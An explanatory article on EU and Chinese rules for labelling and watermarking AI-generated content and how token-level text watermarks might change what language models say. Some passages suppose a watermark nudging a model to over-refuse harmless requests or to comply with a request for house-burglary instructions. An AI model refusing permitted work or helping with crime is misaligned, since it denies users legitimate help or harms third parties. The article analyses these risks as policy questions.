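# AI labelling and watermarking mandates and their effect on model output

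## How AI output is marked, and which marks change it

AI labelling and watermarking mandates are laws that require companies to mark text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. The European Union and China have both enacted such laws, and California has a narrower one. In 2023, several large American companies promised the White House to build marking tools for sound and pictures. The aim is to make deception harder. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale among the risks.

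Most marks are attached to the content or laid over it, and the AI system produces much the same output as it would without them. Plain text is different because a hidden mark generally has to be in the wording, so the software has to choose words differently. Developers also make models helpful, truthful and safe by adjusting which words they are likely to produce. A law that requires hidden marks in text could therefore affect how models behave.

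### How a language model produces text

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text.

*How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". A model would almost never continue with "sugary", while "overcast" and "grey" are both strong candidates. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" the other 40%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "overcast" if the number is below 0.6 and "grey" otherwise. In a hundred runs of the same prompt, about sixty sentences will end in "overcast".

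A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these odds before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, the 60/40 split becomes roughly 69/31, and at 2 it becomes roughly 55/45. As the temperature approaches zero, the likelier word's probability approaches 100%, leaving almost no randomness.

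Text watermarks of the kind Claude uses depend on that randomness. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from several older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature from its default. Changing either of two related settings, which discard unlikely tokens before the draw, may have the same effect.

### What alignment training does to the probabilities

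Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Its predictions reflect whatever people have written, including bad advice and abuse. Alignment training comes afterwards. In one common version, people or another model compare several responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred ones more probable and responses like the rejected ones less so. After this training, a model that might have started listing tools when asked how to break into a house nearly always starts by declining.

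Each token depends on the ones before it, so the opening of a reply determines much of the rest. Almost every probable continuation of "I'm sorry, but I can't" completes a refusal. Instructions become far more probable after "Sure, here's how", because text that opens that way usually goes on to give them.

In an invented example, a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and with "Sure" the other 5%. If a change to the sampling doubles the odds of "Sure", its probability rises to about 9.5%, so the model slips nearly twice as often. Doubling the odds of "grey" in the weather sentence raises its probability from 40% to 57%, which is a bigger shift in percentage points but does no harm. A change that favours the refusal can cause over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

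### Visible labels, metadata marks and watermarks

Lawyers tend to distinguish marking, which embeds a technical signal in content, from disclosure or labelling, which is a notice that a person can see (DLA Piper, 2026). Marking has two main forms, which work so differently that their effects on model output need to be considered separately.

A **visible label** is a notice added after the model has generated the content, so it doesn't affect how the content is generated. It might be a line above a news article stating that an AI system wrote it, or an icon covering a few pixels in the corner of a deepfake image, a realistic fake of a real person, place or event. The EU has issued three such icons, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that versions carrying a word such as "modified" did significantly better in user tests than versions without one.

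A **metadata mark** is a record of AI origin in a file's data, and it leaves the content itself unchanged. When Claude produces a PNG or JPEG image, Anthropic attaches a cryptographically signed note that follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. A text document saved as a PDF can carry a similar record, but a paragraph copied from a chat window cannot, because it is no longer part of a file. Images can also lose their metadata when they are screenshotted or re-saved, according to Anthropic's help page. IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news media, describes the resulting work for fact-checkers, who upload images by hand to each AI provider's system in turn.

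A **watermark** is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so adding one changes the content. In an image, software can shift the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, and a detector can later pick up the pattern. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, notes that OpenAI uses SynthID, a watermarking technology from Google, on images and audio. Images have plenty of room for such changes because a patch of sky, for example, can be slightly bluer without changing what the picture shows.

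A word can't be changed imperceptibly, as the colour of a pixel can. A provider could add invisible characters to the text, but Bergmann points out that these can break data systems and create security risks, and Claude's watermark does not use them. The remaining option is to mark the text through the choice of tokens. The software combines a secret number, the key, with the last few tokens to compute a number that looks random, then uses that number to choose the next token. In the weather sentence, the number might be 0.71 and give "grey"; after different preceding words, it might be 0.22 and give "overcast". Anyone who holds the key can recompute these numbers and test whether a passage follows them more closely than would be expected by chance. A single match is almost no evidence of a watermark, so detection works poorly on short passages.

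Watermarks differ in how they affect the probability of a model's output. A biasing watermark makes some tokens more likely, so the probability of "grey" might rise from 40% to 57%. A distortion-free watermark leaves the probability of every response unchanged when averaged over all keys, though in practice a company uses particular keys. Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as distortion-free, saying that it changes only the source of the randomness and does not make the model favour "overcast" or "grey". Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes the sampling as biased towards tokens with favourable scores. The two accounts are compatible because the procedure does favour a particular token for a given key and given preceding words, but it favours another after different words, and these biases can cancel out.

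Anthropic also calls the choices that carry the watermark "low-stakes", and many of them are. The watermark acts where the model spreads its probability over several tokens. Where one token is close to certain, as "Mathematica" is after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", almost any draw gives the same word, so the watermark has almost no effect. But a model might split 60/40 between "overcast" and "grey", or between declining a borderline request and answering it, and the probabilities alone don't show which split matters. A distortion-free design should leave both at 60/40 on average, while a biasing one can move either.

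The technology news site 404 Media disputes that even the weather example is harmless, arguing that an author may care a good deal about the subtle difference between two near-synonyms. This is a fair point about prose but a weaker objection to watermarks, because an unmarked model also uses a random number to choose between the words.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires a provider (the body that develops an AI system and places it on the market) to design the system so that people know they are dealing with a machine. This is separate from the duty to mark output, which is in Article 50(2). According to the European Commission's guidelines, a hidden watermark or metadata mark cannot satisfy Article 50(1) on its own, because the person in the conversation does not perceive it. A banner or an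 opening greeting is usually enough.

The duty to disclose that a system is an AI and the duty to mark its output do not always apply together. A coding agent that converses with a programmer has to disclose that it is an AI, but the guidelines exempt the source code it writes from marking. An AI-written article needs a machine-readable mark even though its readers do not converse with an AI.

The duty to inform can also change what a model says. Under the guidelines, a system should disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, and a provider may well need to train or instruct the model to do so. This change is visible and limited to one subject, and a tester can check it by asking. A text watermark, by contrast, operates on any subject, wherever the next token is uncertain.

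### The rules in outline

The AI Act itself does not require anyone to watermark text. The guidelines let providers choose among watermarks, metadata, logging and other techniques, and apply them in the model, during generation or afterwards. The voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which providers can follow to demonstrate compliance, narrows this choice. According to Freshfields, the Code calls for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, since such text cannot carry metadata, and for at least two layers of marking on most other content.

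The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate. Faegre Drinker (2026) put the maximum fine for non-compliance at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

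Some AI text is watermarked even where the law does not require it. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to confine it to one region, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg observes that users cannot turn it off. Under the Commission's guidelines, AI translation is a minor alteration that needs no mark, but Claude's translations carry the watermark anyway because Claude generates every word. The law is also not the only reason companies watermark text, as Google has watermarked Gemini's since 2024, two years before the European duty applied.

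Of the rules in the table below, only the European ones in practice push providers towards a mark that changes how a model picks its words. A deployer, in the second row, is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

| Rule | Kind of mark | Kind of content | Binding? | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), for providers | Machine-readable mark, by a technique of the provider's choice | Text, images, audio, video | Yes | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
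| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), for deployers | Visible label | Deepfakes; text on matters of public interest without human review and editorial responsibility | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Watermark in free-form text over 200 tokens; two or more layers for most other content; visible icons or labels | As in the two rows above | No | Open to signatories since mid-2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Visible label and metadata mark; watermark optional | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Yes | 1 September 2025 |
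| California's AI Transparency Act | Hidden mark, plus a visible label if the user wants one | Images, audio, video | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| White House commitments (US) | Watermark or record of origin | Audio and visual content | No | July 2023 |

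## The European Union: what providers must show about their marks

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as AI-generated. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that meeting only one of these requirements is not enough. A company that hid a perfect watermark in every reply but kept the only detector to itself would break the law.

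The same paragraph requires the provider's technical solutions for both duties to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as current technology allows, taking into account the limits of each kind of content, the cost and the state of the art. Those four criteria determine nearly everything that a provider in the EU has to prove about its marks. They apply to the marks and their detectors, not to the AI system's answers.

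### The four requirements

The Commission's guidelines define the adjectives, which Article 50 leaves undefined. Recital 133, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists suitable techniques such as watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logs, and fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a piece of content and stored for later comparison.

Suppose a chatbot writes a letter to a newspaper. The marking is effective if the editor can use the provider's detector to learn that an AI wrote the letter. It is reliable if the detector correctly identifies the unedited letter, and the many other kinds of text the chatbot produces, without flagging letters written by people. It is robust if the detector still works after someone has cut a paragraph, reworded a few sentences or deliberately tried to remove the mark. It is interoperable if the newspaper can check for this company's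 mark and other companies' marks together, whatever technique each uses.

The Commission judges technical feasibility objectively, so a small company cannot argue that marking is infeasible because it lacks the engineers. However, no provider has to use a technique that is not yet on the market. The state of the art means methods the field accepts as good practice, which may exclude the latest experimental research. Providers can take cost into account when it is out of proportion to how much a mark would help people recognise AI content.

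A provider whose watermark made its model worse could argue that the damage is a cost, or a limitation of text as a type of content. The wording leaves some room for that argument, but the Commission's examples of lighter treatment do not support it. They include a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle, technical documents that stay inside a company, and video-game scenes that nobody records. In these examples a mark would do little good or be impossible to add, but none involves a mark that harms the output.

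Under the guidelines, the duty does not cover source code, single words, image captions, messages that only machines read, or the intermediate reasoning of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision). Excluding reasoning could matter for safety, because many current models reason at length before they reply, and part of that reasoning can concern whether to help at all. A provider may watermark only the reply or both the reasoning and the reply.

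### Dates and enforcement

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, and systems released after that date had to comply from release. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, but only with the marking and detection requirements, so an existing chatbot still had to disclose in August that it was an AI. Providers do not have to mark text their systems generated before August.

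In *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the European Commission approved the content of the guidelines but stated that they would apply only after formal adoption, once translators had finished all the language versions. By early November, the Commission described them as adopted on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which offered them in 23 languages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

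National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise most providers. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the chatbots of the large AI developers. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, which can also act on its own initiative. For chatbots on the market before August, the marking duty took effect only on 2 December, so no authority could have penalised their providers for unmarked text before then.

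An authority can fine a provider whose marks fall short of the four requirements, but Article 50(2) gives it no ground to fine a provider whose marks work well and also make the system less truthful or more willing to help with a crime. Other parts of the AI Act might provide that ground. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, to reduce that risk. This duty could arguably cover a watermark that made such a model more dangerous. In its guidelines, however, the Commission cites Article 55 to point out that marking can itself help reduce risk.

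### How the Code turns four adjectives into tests

Most large providers will show compliance through the Code of Practice. Six independent experts led the drafting, and Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group responsible for marking and detection. The final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, published on 10 June 2026), uses "will" for measures that signatories must carry out and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones.

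The Code is voluntary, but Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have formally assessed it as adequate for demonstrating compliance. Authorities will focus on whether signatories have done what the Code requires, and can count that in their favour when setting fines. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to it. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign, according to City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’*, but still has to comply with the Act.

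A company that does not sign the Code can expect more requests for information. The Commission also suggests that it do a gap analysis, comparing its own methods with the Code's measures one by one, so in practice the Code is the benchmark for non-signatories too.

#### Measure 1.1.2: the watermark

Under Measure 1.1, most content that can spread online needs digitally signed metadata as well as a watermark. This includes "containerised" text, such as a Word document or a PDF. For free-form text, such as a reply in a chat window, only the watermark is compulsory. Measure 1.1.2 exempts very short text, currently anything under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words of English.

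Bontcheva and colleagues accept that watermarks will be less reliable in texts just over that length than in very long ones. Until better detectors become available, a signatory may therefore restrict its text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers.

A company could identify its model's text by keeping a copy of everything the model writes and searching the copies later. Recital 133 lists such logging among the possible techniques. Logging is the main way to trace chat text without affecting the model's choice of words, but the Code lets signatories use it only as a supplement, with privacy safeguards.

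Signatories can choose whether to add the watermark while the model generates text or afterwards. Adding it afterwards usually means that other software rewords part of what the model wrote. The Code also does not distinguish between biasing and distortion-free watermarks. A company could choose a distortion-free design, as Anthropic says it has done, or a biasing one that pushes hard towards certain tokens, and either would comply if the detector worked well enough.

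The one limit is that people must not be able to perceive the watermark. This rules out garbled text, but it would not catch a change in how often a model does something. The invented model from earlier opens with "Sure" instead of a refusal 5% of the time. If a watermark raised this to 9.5%, every reply would still read normally, and the change would show up only if someone sent the same kinds of request many times and counted the answers.

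#### Measures 3.1 to 3.4: the evidence

Measure 3.1 deals with effectiveness, which Bontcheva and colleagues define by what people can do with the detector. Signatories must ensure that people can get a result and understand it. The drafters set no numerical measure for this, but signatories may run panel studies to see how well people interpret the results.

Under Measure 3.2, which covers reliability, a signatory has to demonstrate that its detector has low error rates, both in missing marked text and in flagging unmarked text, though the Code sets no maximum rate. It has to test the detector on samples of its own marked output and of other content, where possible using material that played no part in developing the system. It also has to report how accuracy varies with the length, size, diversity and meaning of the content.

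To test robustness under Measure 3.3, the company damages the marked content and repeats the same measurements. For text, this includes swapping words for synonyms, replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, paraphrasing, translating into another language and back, and printing and scanning a page. The company must also consider deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark to pass off AI text as human or copying a mark onto text that the AI did not write.

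Measure 3.4, on interoperability, works in stages because metadata was the only kind of mark with established standards when the Code came out. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors easier to use together. They can adopt a standard way of querying one another's detectors, build a joint detector, add an openly readable "signpost" that shows which company's detector to use, or choose another method that works comparably well. The method they choose must not weaken the other watermarks in the content.

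#### Measure 4.2: who does the testing

Signatories have to test their marking and detection under conditions that resemble real use, both before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. Eventually they are to use recognised benchmarks, which are standard tests that let a regulator compare companies' results. Until such benchmarks emerge, particularly ones the AI Office endorses, signatories test against their own internal benchmarks and the industry's best practices. They may bring in outside experts. A business that builds on another company's model can rely on that company's test results but remains legally responsible for its own system.

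A company could comply with Commitments 3 and 4 without asking its watermarked model a dangerous question, checking the model's factual accuracy, or comparing its writing with that of the unmarked model. For example, it could test the model's safety without a watermark, then switch the watermark on for release. It would meet both commitments if it measured the detector's error rates on 10,000 marked replies and 10,000 texts by people, measured again after paraphrasing the replies, checked that people understand the detector's results, made the detector available, connected it with other companies' detectors, and documented all of this.

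In Commitment 3, "quality requirements" refers to the quality of the marking and detection, as measured by the four adjectives, not the quality of the text.

The omission matters most for biasing watermarks. A company can make such a mark easier to detect and harder to erase by increasing the bias toward the favoured tokens, but this also moves the model further from the probabilities it learned in training. A stronger bias helps the company meet both Measures 3.2 and 3.3. Companies have strong commercial reasons not to spoil their own products, but these reasons restrain them only if they notice the damage, and the Code does not require them to look for it.

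### The quality clause that disappeared

An earlier version of the Code did address the effect of marks on output. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) covered it under effectiveness in Measure 3.1. The measure would have required marking and detection to be "capable of preserving the quality of the generated content" and not to compromise the functioning of the AI model or system. The draft gave no way of measuring either requirement. Under Measure 4.2, signatories would still have had to test their marking against every measure, including this one, before release, and a regulator could then have asked for the results.

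"Functioning" could reasonably cover a model that had begun to get more facts wrong or to refuse more harmless requests. A company might also have met the requirement with a brief survey of whether readers liked the text, since the draft called for nothing more.

The second draft, published on 5 March 2026 according to Cooley's *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026), removed the clause from Measure 3.1. It kept only one reference to output quality, in an optional measure about developing watermarks that a company could renew or replace. The final Code removed that reference too. The table shows this change and several others that affect text.

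| Subject | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the quality of output | Mandatory | Mentioned only in an optional measure | Not mentioned |
| Very short text | No exemption, but a request for advice | Exempt where a watermark would be unreliable | Exempt below 200 tokens |
| Logging and fingerprinting | Mandatory where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional, and insufficient alone |
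| Watermarks trained into open-weight models | Mandatory | No separate requirement | No separate requirement |
| Detector accuracy | Low error rates | Low error rates, measured by length, entropy and meaning | Low error rates, measured by length, size, diversity and meaning |

The most likely reason for the deletion is that the deleted text went beyond what the AI Act requires. In the introduction to the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain that they made elements of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the Act's obligations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page also states that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Article 50(2) contains four requirements, and preserving output quality is not one of them.

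The surviving parts of the old Measure 3.1 fit this explanation. The December clause also called for marking that was inexpensive, computationally efficient and fast enough to work in real time. Article 50(2) mentions cost, and the final Code still allows for limits on cost, computing time and resources. The drafters removed the parts about quality and functioning, which have no counterpart in the Article. Their introduction does not discuss this deletion, so they may have had another reason, such as a belief that good watermarks do no harm. Neither draft presents the deletion as the result of a test.

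The change in the last row of the table is smaller but still relevant. The final version replaces "entropy" with "diversity", which the Code does not define. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is high when "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and close to zero when "Mathematica" is the only plausible choice. A text watermark acts where entropy is high, so results broken down by entropy would have shown which kinds of text the watermark affected most. Safety testers could have used those results to decide where to look for harm, although the results would not have shown whether there was any.

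Anyone can download the weights, or trained numerical values, of an open-weight model. Whoever runs such a model can switch off a watermark that works at the sampling stage, so the December draft called for developers to train one into the weights, which would have changed the model itself rather than the software that picks its tokens. The requirement was gone by March. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) recommends more research on watermarks built into a model's low-level architecture. If that research succeeds, signatories could still adopt the technique under Measure 1.1, provided they show that it is at least as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as the methods it replaces.

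### Why 200 tokens?

The drafters have given two reasons for exempting very short text. In the introduction to the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues asked for advice on such text because marking it would greatly reduce its "quality and/or utility". By March the exemption depended on whether a watermark in the text would be reliable. The glossary of the final Code sets the threshold at 200 tokens because current techniques can mark a text of that length with at least a basic level of reliability. The drafters expect the threshold to fall as techniques improve.

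In August 2026, Euractiv reported that Bontcheva had defended the 200-token threshold by citing the drafters' original reason for it, which was that quality suffers only in very short texts.

The two reasons are connected. A biasing watermark might divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step and favour one of them. In unmarked text, about 50% of tokens come from the favoured half by chance. If the watermark raises this to 60%, a marked text of 200 tokens will contain about 120 favoured tokens instead of 100. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 7 in either direction, so an excess of 20 stands out at nearly three times the normal variation. A marked text of 50 tokens will contain about 30 favoured tokens instead of 25. Chance typically moves that count by about 3.5, so the excess is only 1.4 times the normal variation, and an excess of that size occurs too often by chance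 to prove much.

To make the mark as easy to detect in the short text as in the long one, the company would have to raise the share of favoured tokens from 60% to 70%. That would double the bias in every word choice, and the writing would probably suffer. So in short texts, a company with a biasing watermark must give up either reliability or quality. A company with a distortion-free watermark cannot add bias without distorting the text, so only reliability suffers. The glossary's explanation therefore applies to every text watermark, while Bontcheva's applies mainly to biasing ones.

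The word "only" in Bontcheva's defence is harder to support. In the example, the watermark favours the same tokens just as strongly in a text of 2,000 tokens as in one of 200. A longer text makes the mark easier to detect, so a company could favour those tokens less strongly, but the Code does not require it to. Length also makes little difference to the choices that matter most to safety. A model's first few tokens often determine whether it refuses, and a watermark that changes those tokens has the same effect however long the rest of the reply is.

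When software adds a watermark during generation, the length of the reply is still unknown at the first word. To be sure of marking every long reply in full, the software has to start at once, so it will also mark many short replies, including two-sentence refusals. A company could avoid this by leaving the opening of each reply unmarked, which would make detection somewhat harder, or by adding the watermark after the text is complete. The Code allows both methods but does not require either. The threshold therefore determines which texts a company must mark but does little to keep shorter texts unmarked.

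The glossary makes any reduction in the threshold depend on detection alone, with no test of quality, which suggests that the drafters did not set the threshold to protect quality. Once detectors can pick up a watermark in 100 tokens, the reason for exempting texts of that length will be gone, regardless of how the watermark affects their quality.

### Artistic works get more protection from labels

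Elsewhere in the same Article, lawmakers did consider the side effects of marking. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, but relaxes this duty for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. A film-maker who uses a deepfake in a satire has to disclose it only in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A small notice in the credits might be enough, for example, whereas a news programme would need a label on the screen.

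In the March draft, Bontcheva and colleagues added that disclosure should not hamper a work's "creative quality". The final Code keeps a separate commitment for artistic works.

Article 50(2) has no such allowance. Its exceptions cover standard editing, changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, and law enforcement. The allowance in Article 50(4) does not cover writing either, because the Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video. If a chatbot writes a satirical short story of 1,000 words, its provider has to mark the text as it would mark a business report, which under the Code means putting a watermark in the choice of words.

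The difference makes sense if a hidden mark does not affect the work. That assumption is safe for most media but weaker for text, for which Article 50(2) makes no separate provision.

### What the authorities have considered

In May 2026, the European Commission (2026) published a study of methods for marking AI-generated text. Besides the requirements of Article 50, it covered how much computing each method needs, how well it suits models that handle several kinds of media, and how much it degrades the text. The study concluded that the methods do not significantly lower text quality. Much like the Code, it recommended watermarks in the text itself and metadata in structured formats.

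This is the closest thing to an official European answer on quality, and it is evidence against the idea that watermarks make AI writing noticeably worse. It leaves open whether watermarks affect a model's conduct, because a well-written reply can still be one the model shouldn't give, such as clear, fluent instructions for breaking into a house. A watermark could leave average quality unchanged and still alter the few replies where a model is about equally likely to help or refuse. The study also treats quality as outside Article 50, as the drafters of the Code appear to have done when they removed their own clause.

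The final Code contains only what the drafters agreed to require, so it can't show whether anyone in Brussels raised a safety concern that the drafters then rejected. Bontcheva and colleagues had 187 written submissions before they published the first draft, and hundreds of participants and observers sent comments on it. The Commission invited AI providers, watermark developers, academics and civil society groups to take part, and it planned for the drafters to use expert studies commissioned by the AI Office. Any of these people could have raised the effect of watermarks on refusals or accuracy. So could officials who worked on the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, or members of the Parliament and Council who proposed amendments to the Act.

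The drafters wrote a duty to preserve the quality of output, then removed it. Neither the two drafts nor the final text specifically requires providers to test whether a marked model is as safe or as truthful as the same model without the mark.

The rules can still change. The Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The benchmarks that Measure 4.2 refers to did not yet exist when the Code was published, and a task force of signatories and other interested parties is to help develop them. Under the current Code, they will measure how well marks and detectors work, and a test of the model's behaviour would need a new measure.

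## China: visible labels and hidden metadata

China also requires companies to mark AI-generated text, but watermarks are optional, including the kind that alters a model's choice of words. A chatbot's answer needs a notice that people can see, and a downloaded file needs a record in its metadata.

### Three layers of rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), known in English as the deep synthesis provisions, sets out the basic duties to mark AI content. It took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulator's term for using algorithms to generate or edit text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Article 16 requires providers to add a technical mark to everything their users produce with the service, and to keep logs. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label if the content might confuse or mislead the public, and lists the services this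 covers, starting with chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person. Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical means to delete, alter or hide the mark or the label.

In March 2025 the regulator and three other government bodies issued more detailed rules, the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish "explicit" labels, which are visible or audible, from "implicit" ones, which include metadata marks and watermarks.

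A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day. The standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets the wording and position of labels and the format of the metadata. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard, describes such standards as having almost the authority of law and sometimes mattering more in practice to compliance staff.

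### What a chatbot's answer must carry

Article 4 of the Measures lets the provider either put the label in the text itself (at the beginning, at the end or somewhere suitable in the middle) or show it on the screen around the text.

Under the standard, a written label must combine "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI" with "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesised) or both. The standard's example for text is "AI生成" ("AI-generated"). A provider can instead attach a small corner mark, similar to a trademark sign, containing the letters "AI". A label on the screen must stay there the whole time, either near the answer or at the top, at the bottom or in the background of the window.

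In translation, an invented answer with the label at the beginning would look like this:

> AI-generated
>
> Beijing will be cold and overcast today, so take a coat.

Some apps showed similar notices before the rules applied. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) describes a traveller whose chatbot had begun to add, "This AI-generated response serves for reference only. Please verify information carefully."

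If the user downloads the answer as a PDF, the provider also has to write a record into the file's metadata. With invented names and numbers, it might read:

```
{"AIGC": {"Label": "1",
          "ContentProducer": "ExampleAI",
          "ProduceID": "A-0042",
          "ReservedCode1": "",
          "ContentPropagator": "ExampleAI",
          "PropagateID": "A-0042",
          "ReservedCode2": ""}}
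```

A "Label" of 1 means the content is AI-generated. The next two fields identify the provider and give the file a unique number. The two "propagator" fields repeat this information at first. When a social media platform later publishes the file, it enters its own name and number there. The reserved fields can hold security data, such as a digital signature that reveals tampering.

The other values of "Label" are for platforms that receive a file without this record. A platform enters 2, for "possibly AI-generated", if the user declares the content to be AI-generated, and 3, for "suspected", if it finds a visible label or other traces of AI itself. It also has to show readers a matching notice.

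Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text* describes a June 2025 draft guide on putting the metadata record into text documents, including PDFs. An answer that stays in the chat window has no metadata, so a watermark is the only hidden mark it can carry. Article 5 of the Measures encourages providers to add watermarks. The standard permits them but states in an annex that they are not required.

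### How to get text without the label

Under Article 9 of the Measures, a provider may supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how they use it. The provider must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months.

Article 9 lifts only the requirement for a visible label, so a downloaded file still needs its metadata. The user also has to declare and label the content before publishing it. The regulator says in a question-and-answer document that this exemption responds to the needs of society and industry. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reproduces the document in Chinese and English.

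The Article 9 route is probably most useful to businesses that build on another company's model. The standard treats a company that offers a model to the public through a programming interface as a provider, but such an interface has no screen to display a notice on. Without Article 9, the provider might have to insert "AI-generated" into all the text it returned.

### When a visible label can affect the text

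Normally the app adds "AI-generated" to a finished answer, so the label can't change whether the model refused or what facts it gave.

This is no longer true if the provider has the model write the label. If a company instructs its chatbot to begin every answer with "AI-generated", those words become the first tokens of the reply and could change the probability of whatever follows, including a refusal. Moving the label to the end would prevent this, but the instruction itself could still affect the reply. The standard doesn't require the model to write the label, and ordinary software can add it more reliably.

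If an app stores the label as part of a chatbot's first answer, the label can also influence the second, because chatbots generally process earlier messages again before each reply. The model may copy the pattern and write a second label, which is the most likely effect and a trivial one. A larger effect is possible, and a tester could look for one by running the same conversations with and without the stored labels. A provider can avoid the problem by displaying the label on the screen and keeping it out of the conversation's text.

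When a service lets users download, copy or export content, Article 4 requires the resulting files to contain a visible label, so copying spreads the label further. Someone might paste the labelled text into another AI system and ask for a summary, and that system might give the passage less weight because of the label. The label would then change the second model's answer without any change to the model that wrote the text.

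A stray label can do more obvious damage in computer code. A Python program whose first line is "AI生成" will not run properly unless the provider turns the label into a comment, which Python ignores. Neither the Measures nor the standard mentions source code, whereas the European Commission's guidelines exempt it from marking. A Chinese provider could argue that code does not need a visible label because it is unlikely to mislead the public, or it could put the label in a comment.

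### A mark that does not affect use

Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions says the technical mark must not affect users' use ("不影响用户使用"). Conventus Law translates this as labels that "do not affect the user experience", which is slightly broader, since a mark could make a service less pleasant without making it harder to use.

Article 5 of the Measures does not repeat the phrase, but it requires providers to add metadata "in accordance with" Article 16. The standard omits the condition. The condition still applies because the deep synthesis provisions do, so China has a binding rule on the side effects of hidden marks. A provision on these side effects in the EU's Code was deleted during drafting.

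Metadata easily meets the condition because it leaves the content unchanged. The condition matters more for a provider that chooses to watermark its text. A watermark that garbled sentences would clearly affect use. One that made the chatbot refuse harmless requests arguably would too, since people couldn't use the chatbot for those tasks.

The condition fits other safety problems less well. If a watermark makes a chatbot more willing to explain how to break into a house, the would-be burglar can still use the service normally, and the harm falls on the householder. False answers are a harder case because they make a service less useful, but a user who believes them may notice nothing wrong.

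Article 16 also does not assign anyone to test for these effects, and it sets no limit on them. Other articles do require assessments. Article 15 requires providers to review their algorithms regularly and to have a security assessment for tools that generate faces or voices, or certain content touching on national security or the public interest. Article 20 requires a security assessment for new products that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article 12 of the Measures requires providers to submit material about their labelling when they file their algorithms or undergo safety assessments.

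Officials could therefore receive information about a model's safety and its marks together. It would make sense to check then whether a watermarked model behaves like the unmarked one, but none of these articles calls for that comparison. The comparison would have little point for a model that uses only metadata and labels added after the output is generated.

### Why China left watermarks optional

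The regulator published a draft of the Measures in September 2024 and invited comments until 14 October (China Daily, 2024). Its questions and answers on the final version explain that hidden marks in text and watermarks in multimedia files remain technically difficult or could raise companies' costs, so it chose cheaper methods for the mandatory part.

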